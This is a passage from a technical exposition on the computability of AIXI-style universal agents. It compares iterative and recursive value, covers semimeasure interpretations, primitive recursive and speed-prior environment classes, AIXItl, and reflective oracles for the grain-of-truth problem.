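| α: reward 1, then the end | 0.5 | 0 |
| β: reward 0.01, then zeros forever | 0.005 | 0.005 |

An agent that maximises the iterative value takes β and collects a hundredth of the reward it could have collected. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the agent can miss almost all of the available reward. If an environment has a 1% chance of ending at every step whatever the agent does, the iterative value of every policy is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

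The iterative value can also change its ranking of plans over time, a problem that Leike and Hutter do not discuss. Suppose that the first reward is 1 whatever the agent does. At the second step, α pays 1 and the environment then ends with probability 1/2, while β pays 0.4 and the environment never ends. All later rewards are 0. With the same discount weights, the iterative values are:

- Before the first step, planning α is worth ½ · (½ + ¼) = 0.375, and planning β is worth ½ + 0.4 · ¼ = 0.6.
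- After the first step, α is worth 0.25 and β is worth 0.2.

At the start, the plan with β is better because it protects the first reward, which counts only if the history never ends. One step later, the formula no longer includes that reward, so α is better. No policy attains the highest iterative value after both histories, so an optimal policy in the usual sense need not exist.

Leike and Hutter's bounds do apply to a policy that chooses one action at a time. Let W(ha) be the highest iterative value available after history h and action a. After each history h, the policy takes an action that maximizes W(ha), and its ε-optimal version takes an action whose W(ha) is within ε of the maximum.

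### Where the extra quantifier comes from

Let f(m) be the expectimax calculation for the iterative value up to step m, before dividing by Γₜ and the probability of h. For any fixed m, an algorithm can approximate f(m) from below, as it can for the recursive value. But f(m) can fall as m grows, while the recursive calculation never does. In the counterexample, f(1) is 0.5, because α has given its reward and the environment has not yet ended. At m = 2 the history after α has zero probability, and f(2) is 0.005. A lower bound on f(m) is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the limit.

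Discounting does not solve this problem. It makes the rewards after step m negligible, but an ending after step m still cancels the earlier rewards. No algorithm can compute in general how much probability will be lost later.

To test whether the optimal iterative value W(h) is below a positive number q, take rational numbers q₁, q₂, … that increase strictly towards q · Γₜ · ν(h), where ν(h) is the probability of the percepts in h. Then W(h) < q exactly when

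there are j and m₀ such that for all m ≥ m₀ and all k, the k-th approximation of f(m) is below qⱼ.

This is a Σ⁰₂ condition, so an algorithm with a halting oracle can approximate W(h) from above. Leike and Hutter call such a function Π⁰₂-computable. (Their 2017 paper corrects an earlier proof, in which Manlio Valenti had found a problem.)

The optimal iterative value is therefore in Δ⁰₃, one level above the recursive value. Breaking ties adds another level, as before, so the optimal policy is in Δ⁰₄. An ε-optimal policy avoids the ties and stays in Δ⁰₃. With a finite lifetime m, the value depends only on f(m), so no limit is needed and the level it added disappears.

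The same difficulty arises in predicting sequences without actions. The measure mixture, a variant of Solomonoff's prior M, counts only programs that print infinite strings. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine for which the measure mixture is not limit computable. For each n, one of the machine's programs prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then adds another zero each time program n halts on the next input. Its output is infinite exactly when program n halts on every input. The rest of the machine is symmetric in zeros and ones, so the string of n + 1 ones and a zero is more probable than the same string with zeros and ones swapped only if this output is infinite. The difference in probability is then 2^(−n−2), and otherwise it is 0. An algorithm that computed this difference in the limit would also decide in the limit whether program n halts on every input, which is impossible because that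 question is Π⁰₂-complete.

### Rewards that last as long as a check succeeds

To show that iterative choices can be Σ⁰₃-hard, Leike and Hutter build an environment in which rewards continue only while a series of checks succeeds. Their proof works for any Σ⁰₃ set. One example is the set of programs that halt on all but finitely many inputs. Program n is in this set exactly when there is an i such that for all j there is a k for which program n halts on input i + j within k steps.

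For each i, the environment ρᵢ first produces n ones and a zero at random, with rewards of 0, as in the earlier Π⁰₂ construction. The next action then has these consequences:

- After α, every reward is 0 and the environment never ends.
- After β, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step as long as the checks succeed. The j-th reward (counting from j = 0) arrives only if program n halts on all the inputs i, i + 1, …, i + j. If it fails to halt on one of them, the environment ends there.

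Each reward depends on only finitely many halting programs, so an algorithm can approximate the probabilities from below. If program n halts on every input from i onwards, β has iterative value 1 in ρᵢ. If any of those inputs makes the program run forever, the value is 0, regardless of how many rewards came first.

The full environment mixes all the ρᵢ with positive weights. In the mixture, α always has value 0, and β has a positive iterative value exactly when program n halts on all but finitely many inputs. An agent that breaks ties in favour of α therefore takes β in exactly that case. The recursive value also includes the early rewards, so β has a positive recursive value if program n halts on even one input, which is only a Σ⁰₁ question.

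Like the earlier Π⁰₂ result, this one depends on the rule for ties, but a second construction avoids that dependence. It changes the environment in which ε-optimal AIXI solved the halting problem. Action α still gives a reward of 1/2 forever, but β now gives a reward of 1 only as long as program n keeps halting on successive inputs. Under the iterative value, β has value 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 otherwise. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so any policy within 1/9 of the best iterative value decides a Π⁰₂-complete problem. For this universal machine, even ε-optimal iterative AIXI is therefore not limit computable. The construction would fail with the recursive value, because if input 1,000 were the first on which program n ran forever, the agent could collect almost all the discounted reward before the environment ended.

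The table gives Leike and Hutter's bounds for the iterative value. The lower bounds hold for specially built environments or chosen universal machines.

| Iterative policy | Infinite horizon | Finite lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in one fixed environment | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| ε-optimal in one fixed environment | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Exact AIXI | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard |
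| ε-optimal AIXI | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |

The finite-lifetime column matches the bounds for the recursive value.

### Stopping as death

The recursive value treats the end of the environment as a reward of 0 at every later step. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) make this precise in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by adding a "death" percept that has reward 0, receives the missing probability, and repeats forever once it appears. The resulting environment is a measure, and every policy has the same recursive value in it as in the original. This does not make the value easier to compute, because an algorithm can in general approximate the missing probability only from above. The new measure belongs to AIXI's class only if it is computable.

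The fixed reward of 0 makes the agent's behaviour depend on where the other rewards lie relative to 0. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and another ends the environment at once. Their values are 0.5 and 0, so the agent chooses the first. If the designer subtracts 1 from every other reward, the values become −0.5 and 0, and the agent chooses to end the environment. If the environment were a measure, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

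Martin and colleagues also prove that when the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance of ending at the next step converges to zero along its own history, even if the true chance does not. For example, compare an environment that ends with probability 1/2 at each step with one that makes the same predictions, rescaled so that it never ends. Each step the agent survives halves the weight of the first relative to the second, so after ten steps the ratio has fallen by a factor of 1,024. Only ending would be evidence for the first environment, and the agent can't learn from that. The result does not cover actions the agent never tries. An agent that always avoids a cliff may still believe that jumping is fatal, so the two definitions of value can still disagree about such actions.

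### Stopping as ignorance

The missing probability may reflect a program that has stalled and makes no further predictions, rather than an ending. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, about his work with Hutter, Cole Wyeth writes that the death interpretation lacks sufficient justification. Their December 2025 paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treats the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

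The paper also replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function u, which assigns a number to each infinite history. For u ≥ 0, it evaluates a policy by the Choquet integral

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure gives to histories with utility at least b. For a measure, this is the ordinary expected utility. For the semimeasures in question and bounded u, it is the lowest expected utility under any measure that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. In effect, all the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

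If 0 is the smallest possible reward, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum then equals the recursive value, with no assumption about death. If 0 is not a possible reward, the two can rank policies differently. In an example from the paper, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With discount weights 2⁻ᵗ, always taking action 1 has value 1 under every definition. Always taking action 2 has iterative value 0 and recursive value 2/3. Its Choquet value works out to 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step.

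Wyeth and Hutter's main computability result is that the optimal Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the environment and the utility function are lower semicomputable and the utility function is also continuous and nonnegative. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility almost exactly. The paper gives only the idea of the proof, which is that an algorithm can approximate from below the worst utility still possible after a finite history and use it as a lower bound on the utility of every continuation.

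Under the death interpretation, one can also assign utilities directly to histories that end. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, but some of these utilities have no Choquet form. With negative rewards, for instance, ending can be better than every continuation, and the value is in general no longer lower semicomputable. The recursive value is limit computable even then. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, those after step m change the value by at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₜ, so a halting oracle is enough to compute the value to any precision.

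These results do not change the levels of exact and ε-optimal AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest instead looking for a well-justified way to redistribute the missing probability, but know of no standard method that would keep the mixture lower semicomputable.

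## Computable, primitive recursive and time-limited environments

If an algorithm can compute an environment's percept probabilities to any requested precision, near-optimal actions are computable too. Exactly optimal actions may not be, because no algorithm can always detect when two actions have equal value. For broad classes of computable environments, a near-optimal policy for the whole class is harder to compute than any single environment in it.

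### One computable measure

Approximation from below is enough to compute any single measure in AIXI's class. For fixed actions, the probabilities of all percept sequences of length t sum to one, so lower bounds on the other sequences give an upper bound on each one. For example, if the only three possible sequences have lower bounds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the probability of the first is between 0.5 and 0.55. This method does not work for a semimeasure, because its total is unknown.

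Leike and Hutter show that the optimal value in such an environment is computable if the discount is. To find the value to within ε, an algorithm ignores all rewards after the ε/2-effective horizon, which changes the value by at most ε/2. This leaves a finite expectimax formula of sums, products and maxima, which the algorithm can compute to within another ε/2.

Taking the action with the highest approximate value, using the halving tolerances described earlier, gives a computable ε-optimal policy. The calculation is impractical. For the effective horizon of 459 steps in the earlier example, with two actions and three percepts, the tree has 6⁴⁵⁹ branches, or about 10³⁵⁷.

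An exactly optimal policy is limit computable. An algorithm can list the actions in a fixed order and, at each stage, guess the first one it has not yet shown to be strictly worse than another. The guess changes only when the current action is eliminated, so with two actions it changes at most once.

Leike and Hutter require only that the discount weights γₜ be computable, but the proof also needs computable totals Γₜ, which computable weights do not guarantee. For a counterexample, let nₜ be the index of the t-th program to halt when all programs are simulated in parallel, and let γₜ = 4^(−nₜ). Each weight is computable. Let an environment produce random bits, with rewards of 0, until the first zero bit. If the agent's next action, at step t, is α, it receives a reward of 1 at that step only. If the action is β, it receives a reward of 1 at every step after t.

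- Infinitely often, nₜ is smaller than every later number in the sequence. Then α is worth at least 3/4 and β at most 1/4, so a 1/4-optimal policy takes α.
- Wherever a 1/4-optimal policy takes α, the weight left after step t is less than 2γₜ.

If such a policy were computable, we could use it to solve the halting problem. To decide whether program n halts, we would search for a step t at which the policy takes α and 2γₜ is below 4⁻ⁿ. Any program that halts later in the simulation has a weight below 4⁻ⁿ, so program n halts only if it has already halted in the simulation. Geometric weights and weights 1/t² avoid this problem because their totals are computable. The rest of this section assumes computable totals.

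### A computable environment with no computable optimal policy

For exact optimality in a computable measure, Leike and Hutter give only an upper bound of limit computability. The following environment, with discount weights 2⁻ᵗ, shows that no better bound holds in general.

The environment first produces n ones and a zero at random, with rewards of 0. The agent then chooses α or β, and the environment starts to run program n on input n, one step of the program for each step of the interaction. Every reward is 0, with at most one exception:

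- If the program halts at its k-th step with output 0, the k-th reward after the choice is 1 for an agent that chose α.
- If it halts at its k-th step with output 1, the k-th reward after the choice is 1 for an agent that chose β.

The right choice has value 2⁻ᵏ and the wrong one has value 0. If the program runs forever or prints something else, the two actions have equal value. Every percept has probability 0, 1/2 or 1 given the history, and an algorithm can compute this probability by running a program for a known number of steps.

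Suppose that a computable policy π were optimal. Then some program, with number d, takes any input n and outputs 1 if π takes α after n ones and a zero, and 0 if π takes β. If π takes α after d ones and a zero, the program outputs 1 on input d, so β was the better action. If π takes β, the program outputs 0, so α was better. In both cases π takes the worse action, which contradicts its optimality.

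The programs that output 0 on their own number and those that output 1 are recursively inseparable, meaning that no decidable set contains all of one group and none of the other. A computable optimal policy would give such a set, namely the numbers n for which it takes α. The rule for breaking ties does not matter, because the policy may take any action on the remaining programs. A simpler environment that rewarded α whenever program n halted would not work, since always taking α would be optimal.

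Separating computably inseparable sets does not require solving the halting problem. By the low basis theorem, a classical result of computability theory, every computable measure has some optimal policy that cannot be used to decide which programs halt. However, a fixed tie-breaking rule can force the optimal policy to solve the halting problem. Suppose action β gives reward 2⁻ᵏ if program n halts at step k and no reward if it never halts, action α gives no reward, and the agent chooses α in a tie. The agent then chooses β exactly when program n halts.

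The environment above would pose no difficulty with a finite horizon, because the expectimax formula would be a finite sum of exact fractions. A small tolerance also removes the difficulty. A program that halts at step 20 makes a difference of about one millionth, so an agent that ignores differences this small can stop the simulation early.

### Best responses in repeated games

Game theorists encountered the same problem in the 1990s. A repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an environment, and a best response is a policy with the highest value at the start. Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that in a large class of discounted games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. They also note that every strategy a finite automaton can play has a best response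 that a finite automaton can play, and that a Turing machine can always find such a response.

*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) determines exactly which games have this property when payoffs are long-run averages. A computable strategy without a computable best response exists whenever the responding player can earn strictly more than its minmax payoff, the most it can get when the opponent chooses the move that limits it most. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because every move has a winning reply, and a player who can compute the opponent's next move plays that reply. The proofs use nearly the same inseparable sets as above, together with strategies that punish the other player for leaving a prescribed path.

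Long-run averages can also make near-optimal policies uncomputable. Change the environment above so that the right choice gives reward 1 at every step from the k-th on. The difference between the long-run averages is then 1, however large k is, so even a policy within 1/2 of the best average would have to separate the inseparable sets. Dargaj and Simonsen report a similar result by Fortnow and Whang for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where some polynomial-time strategy has no computable response that is eventually ε-optimal for any ε > 0. This cannot happen under discounting, because a computable opponent is a computable measure and near-optimal responses are computable.

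### Classes that an algorithm can list

Now suppose the environment is unknown, but a single algorithm, given a number i, a history and a precision, returns the percept probabilities of environment i to that precision. Let environment i have weight 2⁻ⁱ in the mixture, and let environment 1 give every percept the same probability, so that no history has probability zero. The weighted sum of the first N environments approximates the mixture with an error of at most 2⁻ᴺ, the total weight of the rest. The mixture is therefore a computable measure, and every bound for a single computable measure applies to it. In particular, ε-optimal policies are computable and exactly optimal policies are limit computable.

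The number of environments the algorithm must include, N, grows linearly with the length of the history. For example, with four possible percepts, environment 1 gives a history of 1,000 steps a probability of 4⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the mixture gives it at least half that. To compute the mixture's probability for this history to within 1%, the algorithm needs N = 2,008 environments.

The primitive recursive environments form a class of this kind. A function is primitive recursive if some program computes it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Nearly every algorithm in practical use computes such a function. Programs restricted to these loops always halt, and an algorithm can list them because it can recognise them from their text. We turn each program into an environment by having it print a nonnegative whole number for each possible percept and dividing these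 numbers by their sum. If all the numbers are zero, every percept gets the same probability. The resulting list contains only measures and includes every environment whose probabilities are primitive recursive fractions.

No algorithm can list all computable measures, as the section on AIXI showed. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the corresponding argument for functions on whole numbers. If an algorithm could list all the functions f₁, f₂, … that are computable and defined everywhere, then g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would also be computable and defined everywhere, but it would be missing from the list because it differs from each fᵢ at input i. The same argument applied to a list of the primitive recursive functions gives a computable function g that is not primitive recursive, which is not a contradiction.

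A halting oracle can make up for the missing list. Consider the environments whose probabilities some program prints as exact fractions. For each program i and each t, the oracle can determine whether the program prints valid probabilities after every history of at most t steps. As long as it does, let environment i follow the program. From the first failure on, let every percept have the same probability. Each resulting environment is computable, because it either follows a program that never fails or departs from equal probabilities for only finitely many steps. Every environment of the required kind appears in the list. (Suitable rounding lowers the probabilities of any other computable measure by at most a constant factor.)

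This mixture over the computable measures is computable with a halting oracle, and therefore limit computable. Its ε-optimal policies are limit computable and its exactly optimal policies are in Δ⁰₃, the same upper bounds as for AIXI. Admitting environments that stop therefore does not lower the known level of the agent's policy in the arithmetical hierarchy, but it does make the mixture lower semicomputable and a member of its own class. Sterkenburg relatedly criticizes Solomonoff's theory, arguing that once the predictor need not be computable, a mixture over all computable measures looks more natural, and that it yields proper probabilities.

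### Why no primitive recursive policy is near-optimal for its class

A single primitive recursive environment with geometric discounting has a primitive recursive ε-optimal policy, because the depth of the expectimax calculation is known in advance. This does not hold for the mixture over all primitive recursive environments.

If the policy π is primitive recursive, then so is the adversarial environment from the proof that no AIXI is computable, and that environment has some weight w > 0 in this mixture. As before, π eventually falls short of the optimal value by at least about w. So π is neither Bayes-optimal nor near-optimal with a tolerance that shrinks to zero. The argument does not rule out near-optimality with a fixed tolerance larger than w.

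A different adversary, which does not appear in Leike and Hutter's work, also rules out fixed tolerances. Let the environment μ give reward 1 at every step where the agent's action differs from the one π would take after the same history, and 0 otherwise. This environment is deterministic, is primitive recursive if π is, and has weight w(μ) > 0 in the mixture ξ. Let δ be small, and let H be the δ-effective horizon at the agent's current age.

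1. Look for a sequence of H actions for which ξ gives the rewards that μ would pay a probability below 1 − δ. If there is one, let the agent take these actions in μ, and repeat.
2. This exploration must end. Each block of actions multiplies the probability that ξ gives to the whole reward sequence by less than 1 − δ. That probability never falls below w(μ), so there are at most ln(1/w(μ))/δ blocks.
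3. When the exploration ends, ξ predicts the next H rewards of μ with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the agent does. Following π brings H zeros with at least that probability, so it is worth at most 2δ. Always doing something other than π brings H ones with at least that probability, so it is worth at least 1 − 2δ.

After this history, π falls short of the optimal value by at least 1 − 4δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no primitive recursive policy is ε-optimal for any ε below 1. For example, if w(μ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the discount is geometric with γ = 0.99, and δ = 0.01, then the exploration takes fewer than 7,000 blocks of 459 steps, about 3.2 million steps in all, and the shortfall is at least 0.96.

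The history in this proof contains actions that π would not have taken. The definition of ε-optimality covers such histories. If a policy had to be near-optimal only after histories that it can produce, the proof would no longer apply, and the result would again not cover fixed tolerances.

The same construction strengthens the earlier result on AIXI. If π is computable, so is μ, and the proof works unchanged for semimeasures. So for every universal machine and every ε below 1, no computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI. The earlier result for ε = 1/9 needed a specially chosen machine, but it also showed that the policy can solve the halting problem.

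The argument uses little about primitive recursion and applies to any class of environments that contains μ whenever π belongs to the corresponding class of policies. Polynomial-time environments are another such class, so a policy that is near-optimal for all of them must take more than polynomial time.

### Putnam's argument and universal elements

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published the version of this argument without actions, as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a prediction method to be computable and to eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. No method can do both. As in the earlier proof about listing computable measures, for any computable method there is a computable sequence in which each digit is one the method gave no more than about an even chance, so the method never learns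 the sequence.

The mixture over a class meets the first condition for the sequences in that class. Sterkenburg measures a predictor by its log loss, the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the digits that occurred. On every sequence, whether or not it is in the class, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the class by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the predictor's weight. For w = 2⁻²⁰ the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. The mixture over primitive recursive predictors therefore does nearly as well as each of them, but it is not primitive recursive itself, because Putnam's construction would otherwise defeat it.

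Hutter studied systematically which classes contain a universal element, meaning a member that gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, defines seven classes of measures and semimeasures and examines whether each contains an element that dominates another class in this sense. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, continues this work. The central positive example is Solomonoff's prior M, which is lower semicomputable and dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. However, no algorithm can compute M to a requested precision. Other countable classes still have mixtures, but a class may not contain its mixture, as *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* points out.

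Sterkenburg notes that using limit computable predictors does not help, since Putnam's construction also works with a halting oracle. The next table combines these facts with the arguments above. The entries in its last column hold for every tolerance ε between 0 and 1.

| Environment class | Needed to list it | Its mixture | ε-optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive recursive measures | an algorithm | computable, not primitive recursive | some computable, none primitive recursive |
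| Computable measures | a halting oracle | limit computable, not computable | some limit computable, none computable |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | an algorithm | lower semicomputable, so in the class | some limit computable, none computable |
| Limit computable measures | an oracle for Σ⁰₂ questions | Δ⁰₃, not limit computable | some Δ⁰₃, none limit computable |

In the third row, the mixture belongs to its class, but the policy is still too complex for any member of the class to contain it. Researchers have used randomised devices called reflective oracles to build classes that do contain their own Bayes-optimal policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concerns such classes.

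### AIXItl

Computability alone sets no limit on running time. AIXI's prior depends on the length of an environment's program, not on how long the program runs. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes, even an environment with a short description can require extensive computation to predict, and the ideal policy is defined without regard to the agent's own computation. Hutter considered limits on length and time for both environments and policies.

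The environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps per cycle (one action and one percept) form a finite class. According to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a Bayes-optimal agent for this class needs about 2ˡ times the computation of an agent that knows its environment and works under the same limits. For l = 30, the factor is about a billion. It multiplies the computation for the expectimax search, which the agent that knows its environment also has to perform.

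AIXItl limits the policies instead and keeps the universal mixture ξ as its standard of value. It considers programs that output two things in each cycle, an action and an estimate of the value they will achieve in ξ. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* describes the procedure:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all possible proofs of at most l_P bits. Keep each program for which one of them proves that its estimates never exceed its true value.
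2. Discard programs longer than l bits. If a program takes more than t steps in a cycle, stop it and count its estimate as 0.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history and take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because the true values are not computable. Without proofs, a program that always reported a value of 1 would be selected every time. The setup takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each cycle takes time of order 2ˡ · t. With proofs of up to l_P = 1,000 bits and programs of up to l = 100 bits, the setup takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, and each cycle takes about 10³⁰ times the time limit t.

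Measured by these proven estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee is weaker than Bayes-optimality, because AIXItl can pass over an excellent policy if its estimates are too cautious or if the shortest proof of their validity is longer than l_P bits. AIXItl is also not the Bayes-optimal agent for time-limited environments, since it judges policies by a mixture that includes environments of every running time.

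An agent that runs within time t and does at least as well as every other agent within time t could avoid the factor 2ˡ, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* warns that such an agent may not exist, just as no computable measure dominates all computable measures. The adversary μ gives a concrete version of this obstacle when the goal is near-optimality after every history. To set each reward, μ computes only one action of π, so it runs barely slower than π. If the class includes environments that take slightly longer than t, no policy that runs within time t is near-optimal for the class in this sense.

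Another response makes computation part of the decision. *From Grind to Grasp* discusses Hutter's limits alongside work on bounded optimality, which looks for the program that performs best on a given machine, and rational metareasoning, which treats choosing what to compute as a decision. The paper also defines a work-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest extra input with which an agent can reach a required performance within a given amount of computation. An agent can then reduce the computation needed for later decisions by building and keeping useful resources. Including computation in the decision changes the objective, so a policy that is best under the new objective need not be near Bayes-optimal for the original mixture.

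### Speed priors

Another way to limit time is to give slow programs less weight without excluding any. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002 for predicting sequences. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own. Let |p| be the length of a program p, and t(p, x) the number of steps it takes to print a string that begins with x. The two priors are

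S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x) and S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sums run over the programs that print x, and ≈ means equality up to a constant factor. In Solomonoff's prior the corresponding term is 2^(−|p|), whatever the running time. Under S_Kt, all the strings that no program can print within T steps have a total probability of at most 1/T.

This penalty makes the priors computable, because an algorithm can stop once the remaining programs contribute too little to affect the required accuracy. Filan and colleagues run all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of length at most i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so k phases take about k · 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps. For a relative error ε, the programs still missing must contribute less than ε times the prior probability of x.

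- For S_Fast, the missing contribution after k phases is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Every string x of n bits has a probability of at least 2⁻²ⁿ divided by a polynomial, so slightly more than 2n phases are enough. The time is exponential in n.
- For S_Kt, long programs that run quickly may still contribute about 2/(k + 1). Every string has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ divided by a polynomial, so the number of phases grows like 2ⁿ. The time is doubly exponential in n.

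Ignoring polynomial factors, for a string of 20 bits S_Fast needs about 40 phases and 10¹⁴ steps, while S_Kt needs more than a million phases and a number of steps with over 300,000 digits. Computing S_Kt can use much less memory than time. An algorithm can try the programs one after another and stop each after about 2ⁿ steps, so memory exponential in n is enough.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof adapts Putnam's construction to polynomial time. If a polynomial-time algorithm approximated S_Kt closely enough, the sequence that always continues with the less likely digit would also be computable in polynomial time, and S_Kt would make an error at every step of it. This contradicts another result of Filan and colleagues, that S_Kt makes only about log n errors in the first n digits of any sequence computable in polynomial time. The proof for S_Fast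 is similar.

The two priors differ in what they predict well and at what cost:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the worst case | at most exponential, not polynomial | at most doubly exponential, not polynomial |
| Time along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |
| Errors on such a sequence | of order log n | of order log n |
| Extra loss on random sequences from a polynomial-time measure | no useful bound known in 2016 | at most of order √(n log n) |

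The second row is consistent with the lower bound in the first. If a polynomial-time program prints a sequence, it soon gives the string a fairly high prior probability, so few phases are enough. The polynomial depends on the sequence, and no single polynomial covers all strings. For S_Fast, the squared factor 2^(−2|p|) weakens the proof for random sequences, because the programs that encode random digits are long. Filan and colleagues suspect that the good bound fails for these sequences. They also leave a wide gap between the upper and lower time bounds.

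A predictor can run in polynomial time if the class's polynomial time limit is fixed in advance. Filan and colleagues compare their priors with a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who considered measures that a program can compute within a given polynomial time while reading only logarithmically many bits of its description. For each choice of these limits, some polynomial-time measure predicts all the measures within them, but it may fail on measures that need a larger polynomial. S_Kt does not require choosing these limits, but it takes more than polynomial time to compute.

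Filan and colleagues treat only prediction, but their construction extends to agents if the programs read the agent's actions as they print percepts and keep the same weights. The resulting prior is a semimeasure, but it is computable. With nonnegative rewards and the recursive value, this is enough to truncate the expectimax formula at the effective horizon, so an ε-optimal policy is computable. The search requires computation beyond that needed for the prior.

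With geometric discounting, no such policy for S_Kt runs in polynomial time, for any ε below 1. If π did, the adversary μ would too, so its rewards over n steps would have a prior probability of at least one divided by a polynomial in n, instead of at least the constant w(μ). The exploration could then include at most about log n of the n/H blocks that fit in n steps. For large n it must therefore end, and π again falls short by nearly 1.

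## Environment classes that contain their own Bayes-optimal agents

When two Bayesian agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. If an agent's class leaves out the environment that contains the other agent, the true environment has prior weight zero, and no observation can raise that weight. The large classes in the previous sections all have this defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) removes this defect by giving environments and policies access to an oracle that sometimes answers at random. For a suitable oracle, the Bayes-optimal policies are limit computable.

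### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The theorem requires each player's prior to give positive weight to the strategies that the other players actually use, a condition called a "grain of truth". The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class.

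Small classes that contain their own Bayes-optimal policies are easy to find. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of policies that cooperate until step t or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The class has one policy for each t, plus one that never defects first. The Bayes-optimal reply to an unknown member of this class is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property when tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, is added. Against a possible tit-for-tat player, an agent can earn more reward by resuming cooperation after a defection, which the original policies never do.

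Because of the adversarial environment from the previous section, near-optimal policies for a large class lie outside that class. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle. Computing the best predictor's conditional probabilities takes an oracle one level stronger, but giving the environments that oracle enlarges the class, and the oracle can't compute the larger class's best predictor.

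### An oracle that may answer at random

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different kind of oracle in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Let T be a machine that can flip coins and query an oracle O, and that prints 0 or 1 after reading a history x. A query (T, x, p) asks whether T, using O itself, prints 1 on input x with probability above p. The oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

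P(T prints 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T prints 0)

such that O answers yes whenever p < q and no whenever p > q. If p = q, it may answer yes with any fixed probability, using fresh randomness for each call.

If T always halts, q is simply the probability that T prints 1. If T prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, q can be any number from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle thus divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs and turns every machine into a measure. (The 2016 paper uses a slightly looser definition, which lets the oracle randomise anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7.)

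The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose T queries O on whether T prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite, printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Either fixed answer is wrong, because T never prints 1 if O always answers yes and always prints 1 if O always answers no. But if O answers yes with probability 1/2, T prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case p = q, where a random answer is allowed. With a threshold of 0.7, O must answer yes with probability 0.3, so that T prints 1 with probability 0.7.

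A reflective oracle must be consistent in this way for all machines and queries at once. The existence proof maps each assignment of probabilities to answers and outputs to the set of assignments that would be correct if machines ran with those answers. An assignment that belongs to its own set gives a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists if the sets are convex and the map has a closed graph. These conditions hold because the oracle may answer with any probability when p = q.

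### Why the Bayes-optimal policy is in the class

For a fixed reflective oracle O, the class of Leike and colleagues consists of the environments defined by machines with access to O, after O has assigned any missing probability. An algorithm can list these machines. Every environment in the class is a measure, and the class includes all computable measures. A machine with access to O can also approximate every percept probability by binary search.

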